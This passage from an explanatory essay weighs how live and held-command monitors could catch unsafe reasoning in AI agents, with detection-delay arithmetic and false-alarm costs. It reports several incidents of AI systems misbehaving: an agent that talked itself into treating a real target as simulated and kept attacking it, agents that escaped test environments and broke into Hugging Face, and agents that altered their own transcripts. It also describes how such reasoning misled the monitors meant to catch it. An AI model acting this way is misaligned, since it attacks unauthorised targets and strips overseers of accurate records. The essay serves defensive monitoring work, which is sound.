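A live monitor can raise an alarm at any token. If it may raise one false alarm per million tokens on average, Lorden's formula gives the shortest expected delay as ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, divided by the evidence per token. At the 0.78 nats per token of Itkin's best score, the delay is 18 tokens, and the alarm would come before the command even if correlation between tokens doubled that delay. An unsafe mode may well be harder to detect than a hallucination. At 0.15 nats per token, the delay would be 92 tokens, and the command would run before the alarm.

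The developers could instead hold every command until the monitor has scored the whole trace before it. The monitor then makes 2,000 decisions per run rather than a million, so each can have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a false alarm. If tokens are independent, a healthy trace has at most that chance of ending with a CUSUM total above ln(2,000), or 7.6.

| | Live alarm | Held command |
|---|---|---|
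| Decisions per run | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Evidence needed | 13.8 nats | 7.6 nats |
| Tokens needed at 0.78 nats each | 18 | 10 |
| Tokens needed at 0.15 nats each | 92 | 51 |

With the weaker signal, 60 tokens supply 9 nats on average, so the monitor would catch most of these commands before they ran. Detection delay matters less because a command doesn't run until the monitor has checked it. If each check takes a second, 2,000 checks add 33 minutes. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so the wait would be tolerable. Holding commands works for agents because their reasoning has no outside effect until a command runs. Holding output suits chatbots less well because users expect to read the answer as the model writes it.

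Holding the command also makes it possible to use a smoother, which helps if the unsafe mode ends before the agent writes the command. An agent could rationalise for three sentences, conclude that the target is simulated, and then write the command in its ordinary working mode. A filter's probability for "rationalising" might have fallen again by then, but a smoother can show that the mode occurred and that the command followed from it.

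Even the whole trace before a command may not include the original rationalisation. The summary that Mythos 5 carried forward in AISI's test already contained words such as "persona" and "sim". An agent that starts from such a summary doesn't need to rationalise again, because the conclusion is already in the summary. Its reasoning could then look like competent work from a false premise. A monitor would have to keep its estimates for earlier traces, or check each summary against the evidence the agent had seen.

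Developers also have to decide which commands count as consequential. In AISI's simulated scenarios, attacks typically went through five stages, beginning with research on an outsider. Creating a fake identity was the first stage with effects outside the exercise, and delivering malicious code came later. Holding commands that create accounts would give reviewers more time than holding only the final upload.

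Developers have some evidence that monitors can give warning early enough, though not from monitors that read activations. In another incident in July, OpenAI agents running a hacking benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. Both companies were testing monitors on attacks they already knew about, which is easier than catching new ones.

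### Responding to an alarm

How much time a false alarm wastes depends on what it triggers. Suppose the agent issues 2,000 commands per run and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, or 20. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Response | Time for one false alarm | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the reasoning | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Ask a second model | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
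| Refer to a person | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Stop the run | all remaining work | almost no run finishes |

Discarding the reasoning and generating it again (resampling) takes little compute and works well when the model entered the bad mode by chance. It would probably not have helped with Mythos 5, which kept attacking in all 25 runs with 16 additions. Resampling until the monitor flags nothing is dangerous. If every new attempt is unsafe and the monitor catches 90% of unsafe attempts, there is a 65% chance that it misses at least one in ten attempts. Training a model against a monitor can likewise weaken the monitor, because it rewards whatever the monitor doesn't flag.

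A second model can judge the command itself, but the first model's reasoning may mislead it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read written reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors would have caught Anthropic's other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because they accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. The experiment with fresh copies of Mythos 5 suggests that it would help to show the second model only the commands and their results. But this would also hide any openly stated bad intention, so it makes sense to run one check with the reasoning and one without.

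A person can find out things that aren't in the transcript. Someone at AISI could have quickly confirmed that the maintainer had no part in the exercise, which would have settled the question that Mythos 5 kept answering wrongly. But people are slow, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop looking carefully. If a second model first correctly cleared 18 of the 20 false alarms, the reviewer would need 20 minutes per run instead of more than three hours.

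Stopping is the safest response to a command that nobody can undo, but it needs a far stricter threshold. Even if each command had only an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, 37% of healthy runs of about 2,000 commands would reach the end. Saving the agent's state makes stopping much less disruptive, because a false alarm then pauses the run for review instead of ending it.

These drawbacks are a reason to set more than one threshold on the same score. A command with a moderate score could go to a second model for review, and one with a high score could be held for a person to review. The same approach would suit flags for unusual processing.

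### Monitors in use

Anthropic now runs monitors in production that draw on its tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey's update describes them as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the results of using such tools on known cases. Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong, and Anthropic's study of activations from its own Mythos 5 incident only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Investigators had weeks to examine that incident, whereas a live monitor would have had to reach a firmer conclusion in seconds.

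The best published figures for activation monitors are for an easier task than detecting unsafe reasoning, because Alfano and colleagues' monitor partly detects what users are asking for. Anthropic's self-assessment, in use since June 2026, also checks for harmful requests. In the Mythos 5 incident, the user's request was legitimate and the model chose the unauthorised target, so a monitor would have had to detect the model's rationalising.

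Most monitoring of agents still relies on what they write, and agents can tamper with that. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts and had altered parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR also could not query the main model involved. To examine activations after an incident, investigators need either a recording that the agent can't access or a preserved copy of the model and its inputs.

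Outsiders usually can't check whether a developer's monitors work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent running outside its developers' control, and that they can be trusted. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.
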